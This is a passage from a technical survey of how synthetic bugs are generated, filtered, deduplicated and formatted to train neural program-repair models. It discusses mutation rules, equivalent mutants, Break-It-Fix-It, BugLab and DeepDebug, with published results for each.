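An equivalent mutant contains no bug, so a training pair made from one teaches the model to "repair" code that was already correct. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that equivalent mutants make up 4% to 39% of mutants in real projects. No procedure can identify all of them, because whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike is undecidable.

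Detectors can still catch many equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on 3,302 Java mutants and 1,088 C mutants, using F1, which combines precision and recall. On Java, language models had F1 scores on average 75% higher than compiler-based detectors, and the best language model took about 0.04 seconds, against 2.4 seconds for the best compiler-based detector. But language models make mistakes, and they need labelled examples of equivalent mutants to learn from.

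A failing test gives stronger evidence. If a reliable test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, the two behave differently. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that relies on the same fact. Engineers see only tests that kill a mutant, so they never have to look at an equivalent mutant. SelfAPR's filter removes equivalent mutants in the same way.

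A mutant can pass every test and still be faulty. The version of `count_above` with `>=` has a real bug, but if no test includes a value equal to the limit, the filter throws the example away. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) reports on 122 Python mutants that a language model had judged equivalent and that had survived all the generated tests. Simple tests could kill 98 of them, and the other 24 were equivalent.

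A person can sometimes tell from reading the code whether a mutation could affect a program's output. For *STMutants* (2026), a collection of faulty programs for industrial controllers, researchers compiled each mutant and traced the changed value to see whether it could reach an output. They dropped two mutants whose changes could not affect any output and kept 108. Checking a hundred or so mutants this way is practical, but checking a million is not.

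### How filtering changes the mix of bugs

A filter changes how common each type of bug is, because some mutations pass it more often than others. Suppose rule i fires with probability wᵢ and a share aᵢ of its mutants pass the filter. Its share of the finished training set is then

wᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ

If two rules fire equally often, but all of the first rule's mutants pass the filter and only 20% of the second's do, the finished set contains them in a ratio of 83 to 17. The second rule would have to fire five times as often as the first to contribute as many mutants.

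*What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (Brancas, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) describes LogMorph, which generates buggy programs in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. The researchers collected 7,201 submissions from 265 students, classified the bugs in 200 submissions that fixed an earlier mistake, and set the frequency of each mutation to match. They left out missing predicates, the most common type of bug, because students often submit unfinished programs on purpose to test one part at a time. LogMorph then discarded any mutant that failed to load or passed all the tests.

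In the 16,000 mutants that remained, most types of bug were within two percentage points of their share of the students' bugs. The main exception was mistakes with the cut, an operator that stops Prolog from looking for further solutions. These made up 6.93% of the students' bugs but only 1.30% of the synthetic ones, because adding or removing a cut often left the test results unchanged. Nearly every mutant with a wrong variable or argument failed a test, so Brancas and colleagues compensated by reducing the frequencies of those two mutations by 6 and 4 percentage points.

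Matching the frequencies doesn't guarantee realistic bugs. For mutations that required new code, LogMorph used a program synthesiser, which once inserted a condition comparing an empty list with an unused variable. The filter kept the program because Prolog accepts the condition and the program fails its tests, but Brancas and colleagues point out that no student would write it. They haven't trained a repair model on the data, so it is still unknown whether the closer match improves repair.

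A study of proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a compiler check them, suggests that the mix affects what a model learns. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) describes how 39,492 valid proofs were used to produce 260,125 broken ones. About 83% came from two rules, one that swaps a theorem for a related one and one that swaps a proof command for a similar one. In the rest, a language model rewrote one or more lines incorrectly. The researchers kept only distinct proofs that failed to compile, then trained several models and tested them on held-out broken proofs.

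| Type of error | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped theorem | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Swapped command | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| One line rewritten by a model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines rewritten by a model | 19.4% | 20.8% |

These figures are for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model already trained to write proofs. Further training roughly doubled or tripled its success on the two common types and made almost no difference to the others. This may be because the rewritten lines were rare in the training data, but they may also be harder to learn from. Wang and colleagues tested only on errors they had planted, so their results don't show how well the model would repair mistakes made by people.

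Stricter filtering also leaves less data. *MUFIN* (Silva, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compared filters while using SelfAPR's rules to bootstrap a bug-generating model. Its best repair model came from keeping every mutant that compiled, whether or not it failed a test. That filter lets equivalent mutants through, yet both stricter and looser filters gave worse results. The paper explains this as a trade-off between the quality and number of examples. So a training set can tolerate some harmless mutations if removing them would also remove many useful bugs.

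### Duplicates and leaks between training and test data

Different rules can produce the same damaged program, and programmers copy code between projects, so the data can contain duplicates. Duplicates get too much weight in training. They do more harm when copies end up in both the training and test sets, because the model can then score well by reproducing fixes from the training set.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, expresses the effect on a test score as

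measured score = (1 − d) × score without repeats + d × score on the extra copies

where d is the share of the test set made up of extra copies. If a model gets 40% on distinct examples and 90% on the copies, and a fifth of the examples are copies, it appears to score 50%. In some of Allamanis's experiments, duplicates inflated the results by up to 100%.

Overlap between training and test sets has greatly inflated reported accuracy on real repair data. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, re-examined VulRepair, a model that fixes security flaws and had a reported accuracy of 44%. Its data came from two overlapping collections of real fixes. After removing repeats within each set, they found 796 examples that appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy fell to 13% when they removed these from the test set, and to 9% when they removed them from the training set instead.

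Searching for identical text misses some copies. Allamanis compared the names and literal values in each pair of files, and treated two files as duplicates if the overlap was above 80% when each word was counted once and above 70% when repeats were counted. By this measure, a function and a mutant with one swapped operator are identical, because the names and values haven't changed. It is therefore easier to remove near-duplicates before making the mutants.

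Mutation can also leak test answers into the training set, because one correct program can produce dozens of examples. One damaged copy of `count_above` ends with `return v` instead of `return n`, while another is missing only a colon and still contains `return n`. If the second copy is in the training set and the first is in the test set, the model has been trained on the answer. Wang and colleagues prevented this by putting all the broken versions of a theorem in the same set. They also gave every theorem the same name, so that the model couldn't use names to recognise theorems it had seen elsewhere.

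Code within a project tends to repeat the same names and habits, so many researchers put each project entirely in either the training set or the test set. In one large Java collection, Allamanis found that 24.1% of the test files duplicated training files after a random split, but only 8.9% did after a split by project. The choice of split can also change a model's score considerably. On *JavaVulBench* (2026), a test of detecting security flaws, the small code model UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.446 with a random split and 0.298 when the test projects were absent from training.

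Reusing someone else's training data makes it harder to check that training and test data are separate. *NARRepair* (2024) trained its model on 837,059 of SelfAPR's examples plus others from GitHub, and tested it on *Defects4J* and *QuixBugs*. It removed projects related to both test sets from the GitHub data, but the SelfAPR examples come from the *Defects4J* projects, so the model had still trained on earlier versions of the code it was tested on.

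Ye and colleagues deliberately allowed that overlap and split their data by time instead. The training code predates the bugs in the test set, as it would if a company trained a model on its own project and used it on later bugs. For that use, the relevant result is 65 of 388. Someone using the model on an unfamiliar project can expect something closer to 45.

### Rejecting bad mutations before making them

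Compiling and testing a million programs takes a lot of computation. Each rejected mutant wastes some of it, and the waste is greater when a language model writes the mutations. In *BugGen 2.0*, Luu, Quinn and colleagues (2026) reduced this waste for hardware bugs, which are faults in the code that describes a computer chip. In their earlier system, a language model chose where to change the code and what kind of change to make. It often chose combinations that could not work, and sometimes tried them again after they had failed.

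BugGen 2.0 uses ordinary software to analyse the code and list which of 16 types of mutation could work on each line. For instance, it rules out swapping two signals of different widths. It then picks up to three lines from different parts of the file and asks a language model to write only those changes. It keeps the result if it compiles and at least two tests fail.

The choice of mutation type also depends on past results. Each type starts with a penalty score f of 0, which rises by one when the type fails to produce valid code and falls by one when it succeeds, but never below 0. The chance of choosing a type is proportional to 0.75ᶠ, so after three failures in a row it has 42% of its original weight. If the type has already been used in the same program, its weight is reduced by a further 30%.

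Luu and colleagues switched these parts off one at a time while generating bugs in the design of an encryption unit. The complete system produced all 140 bugs they asked for, using about 4,400 tokens of language-model text per bug. The initial compatibility check reduced token use far more than the penalty scores did. Without the check, the system used 22,100 tokens per bug and had produced only 117 bugs when it reached the two-day limit. With only the penalty scores turned off, it used 4,800 tokens per bug.

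However, the penalty scores tend to make the mix of bugs less realistic. LogMorph's developers adjusted their frequencies to keep the mix close to the students' mistakes, whereas BugGen 2.0 moves away from any type that is hard to produce, even if it is common in real designs. It still produced 14 to 16 of the 16 types on each of the five designs tested. Luu and colleagues did not train a repair model on the bugs, so their results show the resources needed to make the bugs but not how useful they are for training.

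The researchers also tried to reduce the amount of testing. Once a bug had passed the filter, the system made other changes at the same places, tested some of them and estimated how many of the rest would pass. When the researchers tested every variant on the encryption unit, 22% didn't cause even one test to fail, which was a looser standard than the filter's. An estimate of the total is enough for planning, but it doesn't show which variants would pass. Adding the untested ones to a repair model's training data would bring back the harmless mutations that the filter was meant to remove.

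## Training a second model to make the bugs

Hand-written rules limit a repair model's training to the mistakes the rule-writers thought of. DeepFix's rules didn't produce misspelt names, for example, so its network wasn't trained to correct them. Another approach is to train a neural network to turn correct code into faulty code, and to train the repair model on its output. This bug-making model takes the surrounding code as input, so it can produce a mistake that suits a particular line.

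A bug-making model also needs training data, which some researchers get by reversing the fixes in version histories. Break-It-Fix-It starts from real faulty code without fixes and keeps the attempted repairs that pass a checker. BugLab needs only correct code and trains its bug-making model to find changes that the repair model fails to undo.

### Reversing real fixes

An ordinary translation network learns to insert bugs when it is trained on bug-fixing commits in reverse, with the corrected code as input and the faulty code as the target. Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) did this for Java in *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes* to produce mutants for evaluating test suites. Their results also show what a network learns from reversed fixes.

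They searched public GitHub activity from 2011 to 2017 for commit messages that paired a word such as "fix" with a word such as "bug". They kept only Java changes and dropped commits that touched more than five Java files, which left 787,178 commits containing about 2.3 million changed methods. A limit of 50 tokens per method and a few other filters reduced the number of methods to about 380,000.

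They also dropped every pair whose faulty version used a name missing from the fixed version. Like DeepFix, the system replaces most names with placeholders such as `VAR_1`, and it can't turn a new placeholder back into a real name. So it can produce a call to the wrong function only if that function already appears in the method or is one of 272 common names and values that the researchers left unchanged.

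Given the fixed version of an unfamiliar method, two versions of the network reproduced the original bug exactly in 17% and 21% of cases. This is a demanding test, because any method can go wrong in many ways. More than 98% of the outputs were valid Java syntax. One of the reproduced bugs looks like this, with illustrative names in place of the placeholders:

```java
// fixed
Ref<Item> r = this.items.remove(index);
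return null != r ? r.get() : null;

// buggy
return this.items.remove(index).get();
```

The fixed version checks that the list returned something before using the result, while the buggy version crashes if the list returned nothing. None of the standard mutation rules makes this change.

Tufano and colleagues also sorted the fixes into five groups by kind of edit and trained a separate network on each. These networks reproduced between 9% and 45% of the original bugs. They had an advantage over the general networks because each was tested only on cases from its own group, which had a narrower range of possible bugs.

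The general networks returned their input unchanged in 27% to 31% of cases. When they did alter a method, they nearly always deleted something. Some deletion is expected because 72% of the real fixes added code, and reversing them removes it. But the networks deleted code more often than the real fixes would suggest. In the version that reproduced 17% of the bugs, 91% of the altered outputs were shorter than the input. A repair model trained on such bugs would see many examples of adding missing code and few of removing or replacing wrong code.

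In *DeepDebug*, Drain, Clement and colleagues (2021) used reversed bug fixes to train a repair model for Python. They searched 100,000 repositories for commits with "fix" in the message, which gave 1.1 million edited methods. They trained one transformer on these fixes and another on the same fixes reversed, so that it learned to add bugs. They used the second model to make several buggy versions of each of 1.3 million functions, which produced 18 million training pairs for the final repair model.

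Researchers in machine translation call this back-translation. To train a French-to-English translator, they use a second model to turn plentiful English text into rough French, and the translator learns to recover the original English. In program repair, the second model turns correct code into buggy code, and the repair model learns to recover the correct version.

The generated bugs fit the surrounding code better than random changes would have. In one function, the model replaced `kwargs.pop` with `kwargs.get`, which reads a value but leaves it in the dictionary. In another, it deleted the `break` that ended a loop at the first match, so the function returned the last match instead. Drain and colleagues give the example of a model swapping `get_key` for `get_value`, whereas a simple rule might pick an unrelated function such as `reverse_list`.

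They also list several faults in the generated bugs:

- The model often refers to attributes that don't exist. Showing it more of the file reduces the problem without removing it.
- It makes too many bugs that look like half-finished restructuring, such as a renamed attribute or a changed function signature.
- It makes too few typos and syntax errors, because programmers usually catch these before committing.
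- Some changes are superficial. Replacing `is not None` with `!= None`, for instance, makes practically no difference.
- In about a fifth of samples, the model stops writing too early. This caused most of the syntax errors, and the researchers filtered out 90% of the bugs that contained one.

The excess of half-finished restructuring probably comes from the unrelated edits that Herbold and colleagues found in bug-fixing commits. A model trained on reversed commits learns to undo those edits as well as the fixes.

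For a second stage of training, Drain and colleagues ran the test suites of thousands of repositories. They planted generated bugs in functions whose tests passed, reran the tests and kept only the changes that made a test fail. The failing tests produced stack traces, which list the function calls in progress when the program failed, and the researchers added these to the repair model's input.

DeepDebug tested its repair model on 523 generated bugs from 100 other repositories, telling it which function was faulty. The repair model fixed 68% of the bugs on the first attempt and 90% within ten. Adding stack traces raised those rates to 75% and 97%. But the test bugs came from the same model that made the training bugs, so these scores mainly measure how well the repair model undoes the bug-making model's changes.

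DeepDebug's results on other bugs were more mixed. Training on generated bugs instead of the original fixes lowered the loss on real programmers' held-out commits by about 11% when the model saw only the edited method, but raised it by about 1% when the model also saw the surrounding file. DeepDebug correctly fixed 21 of the 40 programs in *QuixBugs* with up to 100 attempts at each, while the best earlier learned system had fixed 13.

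Large general-purpose models can write bugs on request, but the results have often been poor. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) give examples in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, planted a bug and added a comment pointing to it. They instead trained an open model on 10,310 pairs of accepted and rejected submissions to programming problems, with both submissions in each pair written by the same person. When the model had to write the whole faulty program, it often copied the correct one unchanged, much as Tufano and colleagues' network had. It did better when it wrote only a diff, which marks the lines to delete and insert.

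The researchers ran this model ten times on each of 3,438 correct programs. They discarded any output that duplicated another, was unchanged or heavily altered, did not parse, or still passed its tests. They released the remaining 12,629 faulty programs, about 37% of the attempts, as a test set for repair models.

*Semantic bug seeding* (2021), by Patra and Pradel, describes SemSeed, which uses past fixes to create new bugs without training a network to write them. For example, one JavaScript fix changed the faulty `process.platform !== 'win32'` to `process.platform === 'darwin'`. SemSeed searches other programs for code that resembles the corrected version in form and meaning, such as `process.arch === 'x64'`, and inserts a similar bug there. To compare meaning, it uses embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for names and values that programmers use in similar ways.

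To do this, it has to find a value that relates to `'x64'` as `'win32'` relates to `'darwin'`. It computes

vector('x64') + vector('win32') − vector('darwin')

then averages the result with similar calculations for the other names and picks the token with the nearest vector. In this case that is `'x86'`, and the planted bug is `process.arch !== 'x86'`. Tufano and colleagues had to leave out most bugs that introduce a new name. In SemSeed's data, 62% of the bug patterns needed a name or value that the correct code did not contain.

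SemSeed exactly reproduced 47 of 53 real bugs, while a version that ignored the meaning of names reproduced 16. SemSeed's developers chose the 53 from a held-out set of 720 because, for each one, an earlier fix had the same pattern and the necessary tokens were available. The 47 bugs it reproduced are about 7% of the full held-out set.

### Break-It-Fix-It: learning from faulty code without fixes

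For *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) collected about 3 million short Python snippets from GitHub that parsed and 38,000 that did not. They held back 15,000 of the faulty snippets for testing, which left 23,000 for training, none with a known fix.

They began by damaging correct snippets at random. Each change dropped, inserted or replaced one to three tokens. They trained an initial repair model, f, to undo this damage and an initial bug-making model, b, to produce it. The Python parser served as the checker, c, with c(x) = 1 if it accepts a snippet x and c(x) = 0 if it rejects it. The two models then went through this cycle twice:

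1. Run f on every real faulty snippet x and keep the attempts that parse: F = {(x, f(x)) : c(f(x)) = 1}.
2. Train b on F in reverse, from fixed code to faulty code.
3. Run b on every correct snippet y and keep the results that do not parse: B = {(b(y), y) : c(b(y)) = 0}.
4. Train f on both sets of pairs, F ∪ B, from faulty code to fixed code.

The line `raise OSError, "msg"` was valid in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3. If the repair model changes it to `raise OSError("msg")` in step 1, the parser accepts the result and the pair goes into F. In step 2, the bug-making model learns from the pair to write a comma in place of the parentheses. In step 3, it takes a correct function containing `raise ValueError("duplicate")` and changes the line to `raise ValueError, "duplicate"`. The parser rejects the result, so this second pair goes into B. In step 4, the repair model trains on both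 pairs. Yasunaga and Liang show an output of this kind from their bug-making model after one round.

If the repair model fails to fix a faulty snippet in the first round, the snippet stays out of F, and the improved model tries it again in the second round. The initial model fixed 62.0% of the test snippets. If it did about as well on the training snippets, the first round began with roughly 14,000 repaired real errors.

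After two rounds, the repair model fixed 90.5% of the test snippets. The improvement varied greatly by type of error.

| Type of error | Test snippets | Initial model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair of parentheses | 698 | 13.8% | 89.4% |
| Unexpected indentation | 1,966 | 24.6% | 88.4% |
| Missing indentation | 4,311 | 46.4% | 85.3% |
| Misused comma, as in the `raise` example | 1,138 | 61.3% | 99.4% |
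| Unclosed parenthesis inside another pair | 3,014 | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Missing colon | 663 | 98.3% | 98.0% |

Random damage easily produces a missing colon, because it takes only one deletion, and the initial model already fixed nearly all of those errors. It almost never produces a redundant pair of parentheses, because it would have to insert both parentheses in exactly the right places. Indentation errors are similarly hard to produce at random. In one example, the initial model indented a line correctly but did not adjust the line after it. Even the few successes on such errors in step 1 gave both models real examples to learn from.

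To see where the gain came from, Yasunaga and Liang trained several reduced versions of the system.

| Training after the initial model | Real errors fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| More synthetic errors only | about 63% |
| Checked repairs of real errors, no bug-making model (FixerOnly) | 88.6% |
| Full cycle | 90.5% |
| Full cycle with a tenth of the real errors | 86.7% |
| Full cycle, repair model trained only on generated errors | 84.6% |
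| Full cycle without the checker | 84.0% |
| Plain back-translation, with neither of these parts | 80.1% |

Training the initial model further on synthetic errors made almost no difference, so too little training did not explain its lower fix rate. Most of the improvement came from training on the real faulty snippets and the repairs that passed the parser. Adding the bug-making model raised the fix rate from 88.6% to 90.5% with all 23,000 real snippets, and from 78.5% to 86.7% with about 2,300. It helped more when real errors were scarce because it could copy their patterns into millions of correct snippets.

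Even plain back-translation did far better than more training on synthetic errors. Its bug-making model learns from real faulty snippets, but the method never checks whether a repair or a bug is genuine. Some training pairs therefore contain failed repairs, and others contain "bugs" that don't break the code. When a repair fails, the bug-making model trains on faulty code as an example of correct code.

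Yasunaga and Liang also applied the cycle to the DeepFix student programs, with DrRepair as the initial model, and raised the fix rate from 66.1% to 71.7%. The smaller gain makes sense because DrRepair's hand-written rules already imitated many of the students' errors.

On the Python data, a repair counted as a success if it parsed and differed from the original by fewer than five tokens. By this standard, `raise OSError` is an acceptable repair of `raise OSError, "msg"`, even though it drops the message. If the repair model made that change in step 1, the pair would enter the training data and train the model to delete error messages. Yasunaga and Liang acknowledge that they could not automatically check whether a repair preserved the meaning and relied on the edit limit instead.

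### BugLab: making bugs that are hard to find

Allamanis and colleagues trained their system, BugLab, without any real bugs. BugLab has two networks. A selector chooses a change to make in a correct Python function, and a detector has to find the change and undo it. After training, only the detector is needed.

The selector chooses from a fixed list of small edits, which cover four classes of bug:

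- using the wrong variable, chosen from those already defined at that point
- swapping two arguments in a function call
- using the wrong operator, such as `<` in place of `<=`
- using the wrong fixed value, such as 1 in place of 0 or `True` in place of `False`

For each damaged function s′, the detector's loss L is −ln of the probability it gives to the right location and the right repair together. Ideally, the detector would train on the worst case for every function, which means choosing its weights θ to minimise

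average over functions s of [ the largest L that any single edit to s can cause ]

Finding that largest loss would require running the detector on every possible edit, and a function in the test set had about 130 on average. The selector is a shortcut. It learns to predict which edits will cause a high loss, so that the system can draw a few edits from it instead of trying them all. With φ for the selector's weights, the objective becomes

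max over φ, min over θ: average L over functions s and edits drawn from the selector

The detector trains to reduce its loss, and the selector trains to increase the detector's loss. Because choosing an edit is an all-or-nothing decision, the researchers couldn't adjust both networks in a single calculation, as they would with an ordinary network, so they alternated between them. The selector proposes five edits to a function, and the detector trains on the five damaged versions plus the original, for which the right answer is "no bug". The selector then trains to favour whichever of its edits gave the detector the highest loss.

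Suppose one proposed edit to `count_above` changes `return n` to `return v` and another changes `>` to `>=`. The detector gives the right repair a probability of 0.9 for the first edit and 0.2 for the second, so its losses are 0.11 and 1.61. The selector therefore learns to prefer changing operators in functions like this one. As the detector gets better at spotting changed operators, its loss on these edits falls, which reduces the selector's incentive to choose them over other edits.

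Allamanis and colleagues tested the detector on two sets of programs. RandomBugs contains 761,445 snippets, made by taking functions from unfamiliar packages and adding nine randomly damaged versions of each. PyPIBugs contains real bugs of the same four classes. The figures below are for a network that represents code as a graph of linked parts. They show joint accuracy, which requires both the right location and the right repair.

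| How the training bugs were chosen | RandomBugs | PyPIBugs |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in a fixed set of a million functions | 62.4% | 20.0% |
| At random, with new bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| By the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% |
| By the selector, with extra rewriting of the code | 70.3% | 26.4% |

The extra rewriting was meant to preserve what the code does. It included renaming variables, deleting comments and turning `a < b` into `b > a`.

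Even the best detector did much worse on real bugs than on RandomBugs, with 26.4% accuracy against 70.3%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because about a tenth of RandomBugs is undamaged code. The detector correctly answered "no bug" for only 53.8% of those functions, so its accuracy on the damaged ones alone works out at about 72%, which makes the gap slightly wider. Real bugs were harder to locate than to repair: the detector located 33.5% of them, but chose the right repair 72.0% of the time when given the location.

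Choosing bugs with the selector instead of at random is another useful improvement that barely shows up on a synthetic test. It raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on RandomBugs but by 3.0 points on the real bugs in PyPIBugs. In a transformer, the same change added 0.1 and 3.4 points, respectively. Generating new random bugs throughout training helped the graph network more on RandomBugs, where it added 7.0 points, than on PyPIBugs, where it added only 1.2.

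The researchers also ran the detector on widely used Python packages, where most code is correct. Only 19 of its 1,000 warnings pointed to real bugs. They reported 11 of these to the packages' developers, who had accepted six fixes when the paper appeared. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* also reports that detectors trained on synthetic bugs have a precision below 10% on real repositories, and proposes a second phase of training on real bugs.

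Most of the false warnings concerned fixed values. For example, a program might retry a network request once or twice, and either number could be right. Other warnings proposed a change with no effect, such as replacing `x.find(y) <= -1` with `x.find(y) == -1`. Python's `find` never returns anything below −1, so the two conditions always give the same result. BugLab doesn't run tests on the damaged functions, so it can't reject equivalent mutants like this one.

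The training objective may even encourage such changes. If the selector changes the number of retries from 1 to 2, the detector can't determine from the code which number was there before. It has to guess, so its loss is high, and the selector learns to make more changes of that kind. A high loss therefore doesn't show whether a change is a subtle mistake that a programmer could easily make, an arbitrary choice between two reasonable values, or not a bug at all.

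Allamanis and colleagues confirmed that the selector learned to make harder bugs. They tested one fixed detector on bugs from successive stages of the selector's training, and the detector's joint accuracy fell from 64.2% on bugs made after half a day to 60.5% on bugs made after six and a half days. But the mix of bugs did not come to resemble the mix of real bugs.

| Type of bug | Real bugs (PyPIBugs) | Random insertion | Selector |
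|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 53.8% | 58.6% | 42.5% |
| Wrong comparison operator | 17.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Swapped arguments | 11.9% | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| Wrong true/false operator | 8.1% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
| Wrong fixed value | 3.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Wrong arithmetic or other two-sided operator | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Wrong assignment operator | 1.9% | 8.5% | 5.3% |

About 19% of the randomly inserted bugs would have to change type to match the mix of real bugs, compared with about 24% of the selector's bugs. The selector's mix was therefore slightly less realistic, yet detectors trained on its bugs repaired more real bugs. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that the selector avoids easy bugs, so the detector has to learn deeper patterns in the code. The table isn't enough to test this explanation, because it counts bugs by type and doesn't show how realistic the individual bugs are.

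Later work on coding agents changes the reward to discourage bugs that are impossible to fix. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes an agent that plants bugs for another agent to fix. The first agent gets the highest reward for bugs that the second fixes only occasionally, and is penalized for bugs that the second never fixes.

A bug-making model can also produce likely mistakes instead of difficult ones. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) hides one token in a correct function and uses a language model to estimate which tokens would fit the gap. It rules out the original token and draws a replacement from the rest. For the condition `x <= n`, a standard mutation rule would choose each of the other five comparison operators 20% of the time. The language model gave `<` a probability of 45% and `>` only 6%, so it would more often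 produce the kind of boundary mistake that programmers commonly make.

Richter and Wehrheim trained detectors that locate bugs but do not repair them. In a test on 118 real wrong-variable bugs in Java code, a transformer trained on the language model's replacements located 32.5%, while one trained on random replacements located 18.5%. They then trained the better detector further on two million random replacements. Its score on synthetic bugs rose from 48.5% to 85.1%, but its score on the real bugs fell to 24.5%. That drop is only about ten bugs, and the same extra training raised the share of real wrong-operator bugs located from 43.3% to 48.2%. Still, a developer who chose between the two detectors by their synthetic scores would have picked the worse one for real wrong-variable bugs.

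### Which approach suits which bugs

DeepDebug, Break-It-Fix-It and BugLab each had a different task and test set, so their fix rates can't be ranked. The systems' requirements are easier to compare.

| | Reversed fixes | Break-It-Fix-It | BugLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material needed | Commits that fix bugs | A checker, correct code and faulty code without fixes | Correct code and a list of possible edits |
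| What guides the bug-making model | Bugs fixed in the past | Faulty code that the repair model has managed to fix | The detector's failures |
| How the system removes harmless changes | Tests, where they exist | The checker, for every example | It doesn't |

Reversed fixes are a good source of bugs that survive long enough for someone to commit a correction. They can include changes to several lines, and no one has to list the possible edits in advance. DeepDebug notes that they are a poor source of typos and syntax errors. They also include any other changes the programmer made in the same commit.

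Break-It-Fix-It works well for syntax and compile errors because a parser or compiler can check millions of snippets with little compute. Checking programs that run but give wrong answers would require a test suite, and these programs are also harder to collect because no compiler flags them.

BugLab can train on any collection of working code, including code in a company's private repositories with no useful history. But it can only repair bugs that one of its listed edits would undo, and its training doesn't steer it towards mistakes that people make.

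Language models have since made it easier to find faulty programs that run. In *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (2026), a model writes 16 programs for each of a set of short programming problems with tests. The same model practises repairing the programs that fail, and the ones that pass join a bank of verified solutions.

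## Choosing what the repair model reads, writes and is trained to optimise

Once developers have pairs of faulty and fixed programs, they must choose what the model reads along with the faulty code, what form its answer takes, and how training scores its attempts. These choices can matter a lot. *RepairLLaMA* (Silva, Fang and Monperrus, 2023) trained six versions of one pretrained network on the same real Java fixes, varying only what each version read and wrote. The worst version correctly fixed 3 of 488 real bugs, and the best fixed 144.

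### Four ways to write the same fix

Suppose `count_above` ends with `return v` instead of `return n`. The function has 26 tokens, not counting spaces and line breaks, and one of them is wrong.

| Output format | What the model writes | Bugs it can express | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole function | All 26 tokens, 25 of them copied | Any bug inside the function | One slip in copying can break working code |
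| One replaced line | `return n`, half of it copied | Any bug on that line | Another tool has to find the line first |
| Edit script | "Change line 6 to `return n`", or "find `return v` and write `return n`" | Any bug, including one that needs changes in several places | The line number is wrong, or the search text matches no place or several |
| Two pointers | The position of the `v` on line 6 and the position of an `n` | A wrong token whose replacement already appears in the code | It can't write anything new |

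Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, built a pointer model for wrong-variable bugs in Python. Their recurrent network reads a function and produces two probability distributions over its tokens. The first locates the faulty variable, and the second locates any occurrence of the variable that should replace it. The first distribution also has an extra position that means "no fault". They trained the network to minimise the sum of the two losses, using equal numbers of undamaged functions and functions with one randomly swapped variable.

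An earlier method hid each variable in turn, had a network predict it, and reported a bug if the prediction differed from the original. The network was trained only on functions whose one fault was at the gap, but in use the fault is usually somewhere else. When Vasic and colleagues planted a bug away from the gap, the network's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.2%. At its most permissive setting, the gap-filling method located and repaired 55.8% of planted bugs and classified 42.2% of the undamaged functions as correct. The two-pointer model located and repaired 65.7% of the bugs and classified 84.5% of the undamaged functions as correct. However, it located and repaired only 15.8% of 4,592 likely bugs from company projects.

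A model that repairs code with pointers doesn't have to copy any code, but it can't change `>=` to `>` in `count_above`, because the function contains no `>` to point to. BugLab can make this change because it chooses from a fixed list of edits.

Edit scripts can express almost any change, but the model must identify the right place to edit. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a recent code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write its changes in different formats. The table shows how often its first attempt was correct.

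| Output format | Bug-fixing test | Average of five editing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Line numbers and changed lines only | 12.4% | 14.1% |
| Line numbers, with three unchanged lines on each side | 39.6% | 33.2% |
| Shortest search text that matches only one place | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Search text with at least three unchanged lines | 65.9% | 54.4% |
| Complete functions that contain a change | 67.6% | 57.3% |

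Language models are bad at producing exact line numbers. Numbering the lines in the input helped, but the better of the two line-number formats averaged only 37.7%. Search text works better, but it makes the model write disconnected fragments. Cheng and colleagues think this is why it does worse than writing out whole programs, since the model learned from well-formed code. Replacing complete functions avoids the fragments.

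In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) tested how much error edit scripts can tolerate by converting the correct answers for 482 edits, 328 of them bug fixes, into scripts that name the lines to copy and supply the new text. Randomly shifting the line numbers by at most one cut exact reconstructions from 100% to 15.48%. Search-and-replace scripts made from the correct answers also failed in 6% to 19% of cases, depending on the collection, because the search text could match more than one place.

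Despite that weakness, search-and-replace has a practical advantage over replacing functions because it can also change imports and constants outside any function. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce reported bugs, uses search-and-replace for this reason.

Silva and colleagues also found that diffs did badly on real bugs. When their model had to find the fault itself, it correctly fixed 45 of the 488 bugs by rewriting the whole function. It fixed 24 by writing diffs with three unchanged lines around each change, and 3 by writing diffs with one.

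### How copying hides failure

When the output is a whole line or function, most of it repeats the input, so a network can greatly reduce its loss just by learning to copy. *Patching as Translation* (Ding, Ray and colleagues, 2020) examined about 60,000 one-line fixes from popular Java projects and found that 51% changed a single token. It also measured how much each faulty line overlapped with its fix, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that translation researchers use to compare a translation with a reference. The faulty lines averaged 0.61, higher than the score of about 0.4 that the best translation systems of the time achieved.

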